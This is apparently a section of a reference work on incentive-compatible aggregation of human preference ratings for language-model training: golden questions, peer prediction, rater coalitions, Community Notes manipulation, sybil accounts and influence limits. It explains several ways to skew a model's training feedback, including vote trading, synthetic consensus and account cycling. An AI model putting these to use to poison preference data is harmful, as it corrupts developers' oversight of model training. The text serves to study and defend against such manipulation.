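Suppose ten raters start with equal weights and α is 0.05. Over 200 rounds of checkable questions, one patient rater has a mean squared error of 0.1 and the others have 0.2. The patient rater's share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 23%. The developer then asks which of two political answers is better. The patient rater believes the first is better with probability 0.6, and the others report 0.4. If the patient rater honestly reports 0.6, the weighted average is 0.45, but if they report 1, it is 0.54 and the first answer wins. With a share of only 10%, the same lie would have produced an average of 0.46 and changed nothing.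 The rater loses no weight for lying, because there is never an outcome to check the report against.

Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the developer eventually checks every answer and that raters care only about their weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under pooled RLHF, a rater who cares about the model itself generally gains more the more they exaggerate, so a more extreme report is always better for them. Limiting reports to between 0 and 1 limits how much each lie can affect the model, but that limit rises with the rater's share of the weight.

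The transfer of influence between topics can be a problem even if the rater is honest. Someone who knows a lot about traffic would gain unjustified influence over political answers.

The obvious reply is to keep separate weights for each topic and use equal weights or a median on contested questions. This fits the main recommendation of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, to split annotation into separate dimensions and handle each in the way that suits it. The median's linear regret is not a problem on contested questions, because regret is meaningless without a correct answer.

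Separate weights slow down learning, however. If a developer divides its checkable questions equally among nine topics and each round covers one topic, the bound on total regret triples. Someone also has to decide which questions count as contested, and many are partly about facts and partly about values.

### Test questions with known answers

A developer who can't check every answer can still check some of them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a company that mixes test questions into the work and pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on them. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, because annotators can more easily game a very small set.

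The company's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks slowly as it adds test questions, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the loss to about 42% of its previous size. If annotators put in a fixed amount of effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with n. But as the test becomes more precise, an annotator can reduce their effort to just above the level needed to pass with little risk of failing.

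Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that the company can do better by making pay rise steadily with measured quality. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as much checking reduces it to a quarter. They also propose checking whether each annotator answers consistently, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But they model annotators who save effort by answering at random, and a strategic rater could easily lie consistently.

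Good test questions must have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. The golden-question study uses the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets, the reward model's preferences matched human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

In an experiment with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific, those who passed these questions were more accurate on the remaining work than those who failed. The difference was larger than it was for obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This is good evidence that the questions identify careful annotators, but not that a bonus would make annotators more honest.

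The best test questions are uncontroversial, so they are a weak defence against raters who lie only on contested topics. Testing raters also uses labelling time on questions whose answers the company already knows. If the reward model that selects the questions is biased, the company may pay raters to share the model's bias.

### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction scores a rater by comparing their reports with other people's, so it doesn't need known correct answers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts the idea to comparisons by grouping them in threes. A rater who thinks A is better than B should expect a third response, C, to beat B more often than it beats A. The developer can therefore pay raters based on how well their answers fit other raters' comparisons of C with A and B.

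This relies on raters' preferences being similar enough that one person's opinion predicts another's in the right direction. A rater who knows their taste is unusual may earn more by reporting the usual taste instead.

Most peer-prediction schemes make honesty an equilibrium, meaning it is the best choice if everyone else is honest, but other equilibria can pay more. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which participants saw what each combination of answers would pay. They quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that earned more. People who had no financial reason to be honest were more truthful. The game was much simpler than judging language model responses, but the result is discouraging for a platform whose raters talk to each other.

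*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes comparing such schemes by how much checking against known answers would be equally effective, since experts' time is expensive. A developer that can check some answers may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under fairly natural conditions, paying raters based only on the checked answers requires no more checking than combining the checks with peer prediction, and often less.

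### Letting two models test the user

Cai and Li's method of judging ordinary users by how often they choose the stronger model's response also works without a correct answer to each question. They tested it with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers and random choices supplied the careless ones. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model with seven billion parameters on their answers. The win rates below are against the same model before training:

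| Models that wrote the responses | Chance that the first model wins | All users | After filtering | If attentiveness were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method needs a gap between the two models, since careful and careless users can't be told apart without one. But Cai and Li cite earlier work that found very weak losing responses can make DPO less effective, so a wider gap isn't always better. Users also get worse answers whenever the company shows them the weaker model's response.

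Filtering also discards a fifth of the users. In practice, it could remove people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, but it would probably keep the user in the earlier example who lies about only one topic.

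## Raters who act together

A strategyproof rule stops any rater from gaining by lying alone, but it may still let two raters gain by lying together. The difference is easiest to see in a very large group, where one person's report changes almost nothing under most rules but a few thousand people together can change the result.

A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. The guarantee for the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues covers only one rater lying at a time.

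### One feature and two

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that Moulin's result about the median also applies to coalitions of raters who each have one ideal point on a line.

Suppose five raters want a model's formality to be 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the median is 4. Only the raters at 7 and 9 want a higher value, and their reports are already above the median. To raise it, they need help from someone whose ideal is 4 or less, who would then end up farther from that ideal. The same argument rules out a coalition that wants a lower value.

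If the number of raters is even and the developer takes the midpoint of the two middle reports, a rater can gain by misreporting. For example, if two raters want 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that Moulin's solution is, in essence, to add a fictitious rater.

The protection against coalitions disappears when there are two features. In the following example, constructed for this reference, the policy sets each feature to +1 if the median weight on it is positive and to −1 if negative. To get a rater's utility, multiply their true weight on each feature by that feature's setting and add the results.

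| | True weight on feature 1 | True weight on feature 2 | Utility if all are honest | Utility if A and B collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater C | −5 | −5 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | | | 8 | −8 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and the policy is (−1, −1). If A and B both report (2, 2), both medians become 2 and the policy becomes (+1, +1). A and B each gain 2, while total welfare falls from 8 to −8.

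Neither A nor B could have gained alone. A can't change feature 1, because B and C both report negative weights on it. A could switch feature 2 to +1, but A dislikes that feature, so its utility would fall to −3. The same is true of B with the two features swapped. The two raters are in effect trading votes, with each giving up the feature they care about less.

Trading votes can also raise total welfare. If C's weights were only −0.5 and −0.5, the same deal would raise it from −1 to 1, because a median doesn't depend on how strongly A and B feel about their favourite features.

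The deal is also unstable. The rule is strategyproof for individuals, so each rater does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. If B keeps it but A reports honestly, the policy becomes (+1, −1), which gives A 3 and B −3. Two selfish raters might therefore fail to cooperate in a single round of training. Over many rounds, each can see from the new policy's responses whether the other kept the deal, and stop cooperating if not, so online training probably makes coalitions more stable. One person posing as both raters wouldn't have this problem.

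Replacing the median with another rule is unlikely to fix this. In *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018) study rules that choose a point in two or more dimensions when each person wants it close to their own ideal. They prove that if such a rule doesn't use chance and always respects a unanimous choice, it is group-strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. The result holds for straight-line distance and many similar measures.

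With n people, the total distance under a dictatorship can be n − 1 times the minimum, and randomizing only reduces this to about n/2 times. The theorem assumes that the outcome can be any point in an unlimited space, so it doesn't apply directly to policies with limited settings. However, the two-feature example shows that the problem can still occur with such limits.

A developer can still limit the damage a coalition does by combining reports with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that no minority can fully control this point, however well coordinated it is. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so if five of nine raters report values between 0.4 and 0.6, the other four can't push it outside that range. But in two or more dimensions it isn't strategyproof even for individuals, so a single rater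 can sometimes gain by lying.

### Agreement without a right answer

Collusion can be even easier when the developer has no correct answers and rewards raters for agreeing. Suppose two raters judge the same pairs of responses, either response in a pair is equally likely to be better, and each rater independently picks the better one 80% of the time when honest. They would agree on 68% of pairs if both were honest, but on every pair if both always chose the first response, which would make their labels useless.

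Peer prediction is meant to avoid this by treating a rater's answer as a forecast of the other rater's answer. A rater who thinks the first response is better should expect the other to choose it with probability 0.68, and a rater who thinks the second is better should put that same probability at 0.32. The developer takes the forecast that matches the rater's answer and scores it by its squared error against the other rater's answer. If the other rater is honest, the expected squared error is 0.218 for an honest answer and 0.347 for a false one.

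This makes honesty an equilibrium, but there are others. If the other rater always chooses the first response, doing the same gives an error of only 0.102, so both raters do better by ignoring the responses. The original scheme also requires the developer to know in advance how raters' judgements are related, according to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016).

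Using many questions helps. A method that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 pays raters for agreeing on the same question, minus how often their answers agree on different questions. In the example, the expected payments are:

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first response | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
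| Choose at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Choose the response they think is worse | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the longer response | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes any reward for giving the same answer every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this to questions with more than two answers. Under its Correlated Agreement mechanism, raters earn at least as much by reporting honestly as they would in any other equilibrium, and strictly more than they would by answering without forming a judgement.

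Raters who all reverse their answers earn as much as honest ones, as the fourth row shows. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that Dasgupta and Ghosh's method has an untruthful equilibrium of this kind. The paper on equilibrium selection proves that, in a large class of mechanisms, some agreement to swap the labels always pays at least as much as honesty if the developer doesn't know how judgements are distributed. Researchers therefore often settle for what *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls a strongly truthful mechanism, in which honesty pays more than any strategy except swapping labels. This exception matters fairly little in practice, because swapped labels contain the same information and a few questions with known answers would expose the swap.

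A stronger guarantee is that honesty is each rater's best choice whatever strategy the others use. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) notes that mechanisms with this guarantee exist when raters answer several questions, while the best mechanism for a single question had only the weaker guarantee of Correlated Agreement. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes one approach, which is to pay each rater the mutual information between their reports and another rater's. Mutual information measures how much one set of reports helps predict the other. Raters can't increase it by distorting their honest judgements, because distortion can't make those judgements more informative about somebody else's reports.

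These results are reassuring if raters can only agree beforehand on how to report their judgements, because no such agreement would pay more than honesty. But the proofs assume that a rater's answer depends only on their private judgement. The raters in the last row of the table break this assumption by always choosing the longer response, and they earn almost three times as much as honest raters. Their mutual information is also higher, at 1 bit per question compared with about 0.1 bits for honest raters, so that measure doesn't help either. A developer could catch this coalition with test questions, because the longer response would often be wrong.

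### When a coalition defines the consensus

Systems that learn raters' weights from their agreement with each other have a similar weakness, and a coalition doesn't need a majority to exploit it. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs. Four of them collude to give the wrong answer every time, and each of the six honest raters is right 60% of the time. In a majority vote with ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins 86% of the time, because the coalition wins outright whenever at least two honest raters are wrong. If EM starts from those results, it will estimate a reliability of 0.86 for the colluders and 0.51 for the honest raters, which gives the coalition enough weight to decide every question in the next step.

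If the honest raters were right 90% of the time, the same coalition would win only 29% of the votes. EM would then estimate that the colluders are unreliable and count their answers as evidence for the opposite. A coalition can therefore be smaller when honest raters agree less often, as they may on matters of taste.

When an outside outcome determines which answer is correct, the coalition can no longer vote on it. Under Hao and Duan's mechanism, even 49 colluders out of 50 raters can't protect each other's weights. If the colluders always put a probability of 0.2 on the correct answer, the honest rater always puts 0.8 on it, and the step size is 0.05, the honest rater will have more than half the total weight after 128 rounds. The coalition controls the result until then.

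A coalition can also gain from small lies even when the developer checks the answers. Suppose two raters with equal weights believe the first response is better with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If both report the average, 0.75, their combined squared error is 0.045 lower than if they report honestly, whichever response turns out to be better, so their combined weight is certain to be higher. Each rater expects their own weight to be lower, though, so this appeals only to raters who care about the group's total. The lie doesn't change the weighted average in that round, but it stops the system from learning which of the two is more accurate.

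### Rewarding agreement across divides

Bridging algorithms favour content approved by raters who usually disagree. In principle, this makes a large group of like-minded raters less powerful. X's Community Notes, which publishes users' notes on misleading posts, is the best-documented example. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its central method, which Meta also uses. Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

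μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the overall average level of ratings and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. If both factors are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own score, which normally has to exceed 0.40 before the note appears in public. The algorithm fits all these values by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large values.

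Once the users' values are fixed, scoring a note is like drawing a straight line through a graph of ratings against users' factors. The line's height at a factor of zero determines the note's score. Suppose 100 users with a factor of 0.4 all rate a note helpful (1), and ten users with a factor of −0.4 all rate it unhelpful (0). About 91% of the ratings are favourable, but the line's height at zero is only 0.5, halfway between the two groups' ratings. Leaving out the penalties and differences in generosity, subtracting a μ of 0.17 gives the note a score of 0.33, so it stays hidden. Another thousand helpful ratings from users with a factor of 0.4 wouldn't change the score. If half of the ten opponents rated the note helpful instead, its score would rise to 0.58.

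The same approach could help a developer find responses that people with different views all like. But the evidence on manipulation comes from ratings of notes, not from comparisons used to train a language model.

### Manufactured agreement

A user's position on the scale depends on how they rated earlier notes, so members of a coalition can make themselves appear to disagree. They rate other notes to place themselves on opposite sides, then all support the same target. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. In a simulation with real Community Notes data, 100 fake users reached positions from about −0.4 to 0.4.

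They then estimated how many extra ratings would push a note over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten, assuming the coalition can reach any position from −1 to 1. With the narrower range that the simulated users actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. Notes just under the threshold were much easier to move, and no note scoring below −0.05 needed fewer than ten.

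The analysis also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. This can happen when the note's supporters are all on one side and somebody farther out on that side gives it a low rating. The low rating makes the line steeper, which raises its height in the middle. The algorithm therefore lacks a basic property of the strategyproof voting rules described earlier, which is that extra support never hurts an option.

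These numbers are for the central algorithm without X's other safeguards, and they assume that nobody else rates the note afterwards. In practice, a published note attracts more ratings and can lose its status. Several members of the team work on Community Notes, so they know the system in detail but also have a stake in how secure it looks.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite goal, keeping good notes hidden, in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down every helpful note with a particular political leaning and otherwise rated honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, and other notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to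 rate according to their political leaning, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Raters who marked down helpful notes of every kind could suppress them without coordinating. The algorithm filters out raters when fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match its final decisions. This worked well while bad raters were rare, but when they made up about 12% of raters and always behaved badly, they changed the final decisions. The filter then stopped catching them, and no genuinely helpful notes appeared.

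Neither study documents a real coalition, but the two suggest that targeting one note is much easier than controlling a whole category. Truong and colleagues modelled their simulation on data from about 1.15 million raters, 5% of whom would be about 58,000 people. The simulated algorithm suppressed 30–40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest and unpolarised, so a missing note is poor evidence of manipulation.

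### Detecting coordination

X looks for groups of users whose ratings are unusually similar. It can discard their ratings or check how much a note's score changes without them. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to countering synthetic consensus, because a coalition is easier to spot if it uses the same members on many notes. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Another rule requires several ratings of "helpful" from each side of the scale, but this adds little protection against a coalition that already has members on both sides.

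However, honest raters who share a view also vote alike. Suppose 1,000 honest raters each give their group's usual answer 90% of the time. Any two of them agree on 82% of comparisons and have about a 1.9% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. If they all judged the same 20 comparisons, about 9,400 of the 499,500 pairs of raters would agree every time. A coalition of 20 people who always vote together would add 190 pairs. If a developer flagged every pair that agreed on all 20 comparisons, about 98% of the flagged pairs would be honest.

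Longer histories help, since almost no honest pair would agree on 100 comparisons in a row. But colluders can disagree on purpose now and then, particularly on comparisons they don't care about. Similar votes are stronger evidence when a shared opinion wouldn't explain them, for example if two raters make the same unusual mistakes. If the developer suspects a group that is actually honest, waiting for more ratings does much less harm than removing its members.

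In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group cut the publication rate of targeted notes from about 20% to 1%. The researchers suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes with a particular leaning. The algorithm's estimates of a note's leaning can be inaccurate, especially during an attack, so the platform needs an independent way to classify notes.

Another defence works without identifying who is colluding. X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it asked users for, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from its ordinary score. A coalition can't easily choose which notes its members will be asked to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of users would make manipulating a note about 100 times as expensive.

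Developers who assign comparisons to paid raters at random already have some of this protection. If 5% of raters collude and three people judge each comparison, the colluders have a majority on only 0.7% of comparisons. But they can still agree on a general rule, such as always preferring responses that favour a certain party. They can follow such a rule without judging the same comparisons, and having few comparisons in common also makes them harder to detect.

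Punishing disagreement can make honest raters look coordinated as well. In September 2022, Community Notes began basing users' permission to write notes on how often their ratings matched its final decisions. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between how helpful they rated notes and how well the notes matched their estimated viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the minority side moved closer to the centre, and the share of their ratings given to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users.

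This fits the idea that people in the minority began to vote with the majority to protect their standing. But it isn't conclusive, because the platform made other changes around the same time, such as relaxing its definition of a helpful note.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable once the algorithm has accounted for their viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. On later Community Notes data, this reduced the average prediction error by about 6%. The method would protect a consistent dissenter better than a filter based on consensus does. But a disciplined coalition is also very consistent, so the method could give its members more weight than honest raters who sometimes change their minds.

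## One rater with many accounts

Taking the median of raters' reports on one feature prevents any coalition of real people from gaining by misreporting, but a single person can gain by opening extra accounts. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives an example with three people whose ideal points are 1, 2 and 3. If each reports once, the median is 2. If the first person opens two more accounts and reports 1 from all three, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 1.

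A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several identities. Group-strategyproofness doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes a fixed number of raters and compares the outcome when a coalition lies with the outcome when all its members are honest. In the example, the first person reports their ideal point truthfully, and the extra accounts have no honest reports to compare with because they don't belong to additional people.

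One person controlling many accounts also avoids two problems of a coalition, whose members may have to compromise on a shared goal and may break their agreement. Opening an account may take only an email address, so a rater whose account loses its influence can abandon it and open another.

### False names in auctions

Researchers first studied false names in auctions. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) examines a well-known design that sells several items at once and charges each winner the loss they cause the other bidders. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. The first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If that bidder instead bids 7 for each item under a different name, each name pays only 5, because its bid costs the rival 12 but lets the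 other name gain 7, and the total price drops to 10.

Changing the prices can't solve this in general. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for several items always gives them to the bidders who value them most. Suppose such an auction existed, and a rival valued a pair of items at 12. If two other bidders each wanted one item at 7, each would pay at most about 5, because either would still win with a value just above 5, and the price must stay the same to keep bidders honest. A single bidder who valued the pair at 14 would then have to pay at most about 10, since otherwise they would split their bid between two accounts. But then someone who valued the pair at 11 could claim 14, beat the rival, and make a profit.

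An auction rule can be group-strategyproof without being false-name-proof, and vice versa. For example, suppose a seller sets a fixed price and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No coalition can gain by lying about what the item is worth to its members, but a person who enters under ten names has a better chance of winning.

### How little a vote can count

A bidder who places extra bids in an auction may have to pay for something they don't want. Extra votes usually carry no risk, so the results for voting are worse.

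A rule for choosing between responses A and B should treat them alike and give raters no reason to abstain or to vote from extra accounts. With one vote each, A must then win with probability 1/2. A second vote for A can't raise this probability, or A's supporter would cast it from another account. It can't lower it either, or a real second supporter would do better to abstain. The probability therefore stays at 1/2 at two votes to one, and the same argument applies to every further vote. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that the best such rule follows a unanimous vote but chooses each response with equal probability even when the vote is 100 to one.

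Adding honest raters makes this rule less useful. If each rater independently prefers A with probability 0.9, ten raters all agree about 35% of the time, and 40 raters only 1.5% of the time.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) describes every rule that meets these conditions for any number of options. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. Even if that fixed probability is zero, a response that everybody ranks first out of ten wins only 20% of the time, because the rule usually draws two other responses.

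These results allow the extra accounts to vote in different ways. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider a simpler case, in which one person casts the same vote several times. They prove that if a voting rule never lets anyone gain by doing this or by abstaining, an identical extra vote can't change the result. The result can therefore depend on which rankings people hold, but not on how many people hold each one. If the rule doesn't use chance, it also can't treat all the options alike.

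A developer might accept a rule that favours some outcomes. Todo and colleagues study rules for a single feature on a line that don't use chance, treat all accounts alike and never pick an outcome when another would be better for some people and worse for none. They show that, for raters to gain nothing from false reports or extra accounts, the developer must fix a default in advance. The rule chooses the default if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise chooses the report closest to it.

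The current model's setting would be a natural default. The model would change only if every rater wanted it to move in the same direction, and only by the smallest change any of them wanted. Suppose the current formality is 0, one rater wants to keep it there, and nine want 0.8. The rule keeps it at 0, so the total distance from the raters' ideals is 7.2. Following the majority would reduce that to 0.8. Todo and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the ratio between these totals grows in proportion to the number of raters, even for rules that use chance. They also prove that every rule of the default type is group-strategyproof, so on a line, protection against false names is a stricter requirement than group-strategyproofness.

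Bonifacio and Fioravanti explain a similar result for choosing a set of features. If each rater's opinion of a feature doesn't depend on which other features the model has, a false-name-proof rule can include a feature when at least one rater wants it, or only when all of them do. A developer could require unanimity for risky behaviour, since ten objections would have no more effect than one. But any single account could then block a change.

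### Extra accounts in preference data

Ordinary ways of combining raters' reports are much more responsive than these rules, and a manipulator can exploit them with extra accounts. Suppose ten honest raters put a probability of 0.3 on the first response being better, and a manipulator with one account reports 1. If all accounts have equal weight, the average is 0.36. If the manipulator has ten accounts, they hold half the total weight and the average is 0.65. With an eleventh account, the manipulator would also control the median.

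Following a randomly chosen rater is strategyproof for individuals, but it offers no protection against a rater with many accounts. With ten honest raters, a manipulator who uses ten accounts instead of one raises their chance of selection from 1/11 to 1/2. Methods for corrupted data have the same problem, because their corruption budget has to cover the fraction of false labels rather than the fraction of dishonest people. In this example, the extra accounts raise the corrupted fraction from 9% to 50%.

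Extra accounts matter less if the developer pools comparisons and lets each rater supply as many as they like. A rater who submits 1,000 comparisons from one account has the same effect on a pooled fit as one who submits 100 from each of ten accounts. Extra accounts then mainly help the rater get around per-account limits and make the pattern harder to notice.

### Returning as a newcomer

Weighting accounts by their past accuracy reduces a persistent liar's influence, but only while the liar keeps the same account. Suppose honest raters have a mean squared error of 0.1, the liar has 0.6, and the step size in Hao and Duan's update is 0.05. The liar's weight falls to half of an honest rater's after about 27 rounds, and to a tenth after about 90. Once it falls below a newcomer's weight, the liar can gain influence by opening a new account.

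A low starting weight discourages this but also limits the influence of honest newcomers. The table below compares starting weights when ten established honest raters have equal weights and a manipulator keeps replacing ten accounts. The last column uses Hao and Duan's bound for a newcomer whose squared error is 0.1 lower than that of the established raters.

| Newcomer's weight relative to an established rater's | Share the manipulator can keep | Rounds for the better newcomer to catch up |
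|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| One half | 33% | 139 |
| One tenth | 9% | 461 |
| One hundredth | 1% | 922 |

With weekly updates, 922 rounds would take almost 18 years. A newcomer who is only as accurate as the established raters never catches up, because all their weights shrink at the same rate. If the established raters come mostly from one country or profession, they will keep their advantage over equally accurate raters from other backgrounds.

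A low starting weight doesn't limit the manipulator's total influence either, unless something limits the number of accounts. If each new account had one hundredth of an established rater's weight, 1,000 of them would again have half of the total weight.

### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) bounds the total damage directly. Its method is for recommender systems, where people have a commercial reason to cheat. The paper mentions a side market where people could buy favourable votes on the article site Digg.

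The designer first chooses n, the largest number of false accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage it can tolerate. Every account starts with a credit of c/n. The system then handles ratings of each item one at a time:

1. A new rating would change the system's prediction of how much a target user will like the item.
2. The system shrinks the change so that, at worst, it adds no more error than the account's current credit.
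3. When the target user rates the item, the account gains credit if the change reduced the error and loses credit if it increased it.

Each of n accounts can do at most c/n of damage beyond the improvements it has already made, so together they can do at most c, however few honest raters there are. A rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, because only better predictions earn credit.

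Suppose c is 1, n is 1,000, and the system measures squared error. The prediction is 0.5 and a new account reports 0.9. The limiter lets the account raise the prediction only to about 0.501, because a larger move could add more than 0.001 to the error. If the target user likes the item, the error falls by almost 0.001, so the account's credit nearly doubles. After 11 such successes in a row, the account can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. If it started with a tenth of the credit, it would need only three or four more successes. A useful rater who is sometimes wrong would take longer.

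The system also discards some good advice. Resnick and Sami prove that limiting one honest rater's influence adds a total error, over all the items they rate, of at most order log(n/c). If c is 1, preparing for a million false accounts instead of a thousand doubles this bound.

They also prove that any equally robust method must discard information of this order from each genuine rater in the worst case. The rough reason is that a manipulator with 1,024 accounts could answer ten yes-or-no questions in every possible way, and one account would get them all right by luck. A system that has to withstand that many accounts can't put much trust in ten correct answers. If the number of accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough to trust, and a robust system has to ignore honest raters altogether.

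Applying the limiter to language model training would be difficult for three reasons. First, the damage bound counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that this leaves out effects on later raters, and it would also leave out effects on which responses the next policy generates. Second, the developer needs a target whose ratings it can trust, because a manipulator who controls the target's ratings can award credit to their own accounts. Third, the bound applies to damage minus improvements, so an account could earn credit on traffic questions and use it to do damage on political ones.

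*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that may work better for matters of taste. It limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible preferences. Its motivating example is a game in which players exchange favours, which is quite different from rating a model's responses.

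### Making extra accounts expensive

The coin toss at 100 votes to one is necessary only if extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer assume that each person's first vote is free and that every further vote costs at least f, measured as a fraction of what getting their preferred result is worth to them. If A has at least as many votes as B and both have at least one, the most responsive false-name-proof rule chooses A with probability

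min(1, 1/2 + f × (votes for A − votes for B)).

An extra vote raises A's chance by at most f, so it is never worth more than it costs. With f = 0.15, A wins 65% of the time at two votes to one, 80% at four to two, and always at five to one. If f is at least 1/2, the rule is a majority vote.

The lead that guarantees a win is 1/(2f), which doesn't depend on the number of voters. Large groups usually produce leads bigger than this, so the rule agrees with the majority more often as the group grows. With f = 0.01, even if each voter is equally likely to prefer either response, the rule disagrees with the majority about 10% of the time for 10,000 voters and 1% of the time for a million. But developers often ask only a few raters about each pair of responses. With three raters and f = 0.15, the less popular response would have a 35% chance of winning after a two-to-one vote.

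The cost also has to be large compared with what the manipulator could gain. If an extra account costs $2 and a hobbyist would pay $1,000 to get their way, f is 0.002 and a lead of 250 votes is decisive. If a company would pay $1 million, the lead has to be 250,000 votes. In 2008, Wagman and Conitzer gave solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, as an example of such a cost. CAPTCHAs are probably a smaller obstacle now that AI agents can do many tasks on the web.

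People who share the cost of extra votes can still gain. If f is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each, A's two supporters can each cast one more vote. This raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that prevents this, but it is much less responsive. Under it, with f = 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a large group wins only about 57% of the time.

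Charging for the first account as well would be simpler, but honest people would then have to pay to give feedback. Some would reasonably decide that their one vote wasn't worth the price.

### Checking who the raters are

A developer can also try to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. This is easiest for a labelling firm, because it pays its raters and usually has a name and bank details for each. Several rater accounts that share a bank account are a warning sign. However, a rater can get past these checks by buying or borrowing other people's accounts.

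Public arenas are harder to protect because they depend on votes from strangers. Chatbot Arena's rate limits and login requirement slow manipulation, but their main effect is that an attacker needs more accounts. Fleisig and colleagues could lift many models by two or three places with 2,000 false votes. If a site allowed 100 votes per account, an attacker could cast that many with 20 accounts.

Chat products usually have user accounts already, but opening one may take only an email address or phone number. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings could count only those from paying subscribers or from accounts with a long history of ordinary use, since these accounts are harder to fake. It could also ask randomly chosen users for ratings, as Community Notes does.

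Each of these checks has a price, which will vary between countries and products:

| Defence | Privacy | Coverage | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The company or its contractor handles sensitive data that could leak | Excludes people without an accepted document | People may avoid rating politically sensitive responses under their real name |
| Phone number | Links a person's ratings and prompts to their number | Excludes people without their own phone | Undercounts households that share a phone, while people with several numbers can still vote several times |
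| Fee or subscription | Requires payment details | Excludes people who can't or won't pay | Favours wealthier people and heavy users |
| Long account history | Requires the company to keep records of past activity | Excludes new users | Favours the tastes of established users |
| Random invitations | Requires little extra data | Ignores most of the feedback that users volunteer | Depends on who accepts the invitation |

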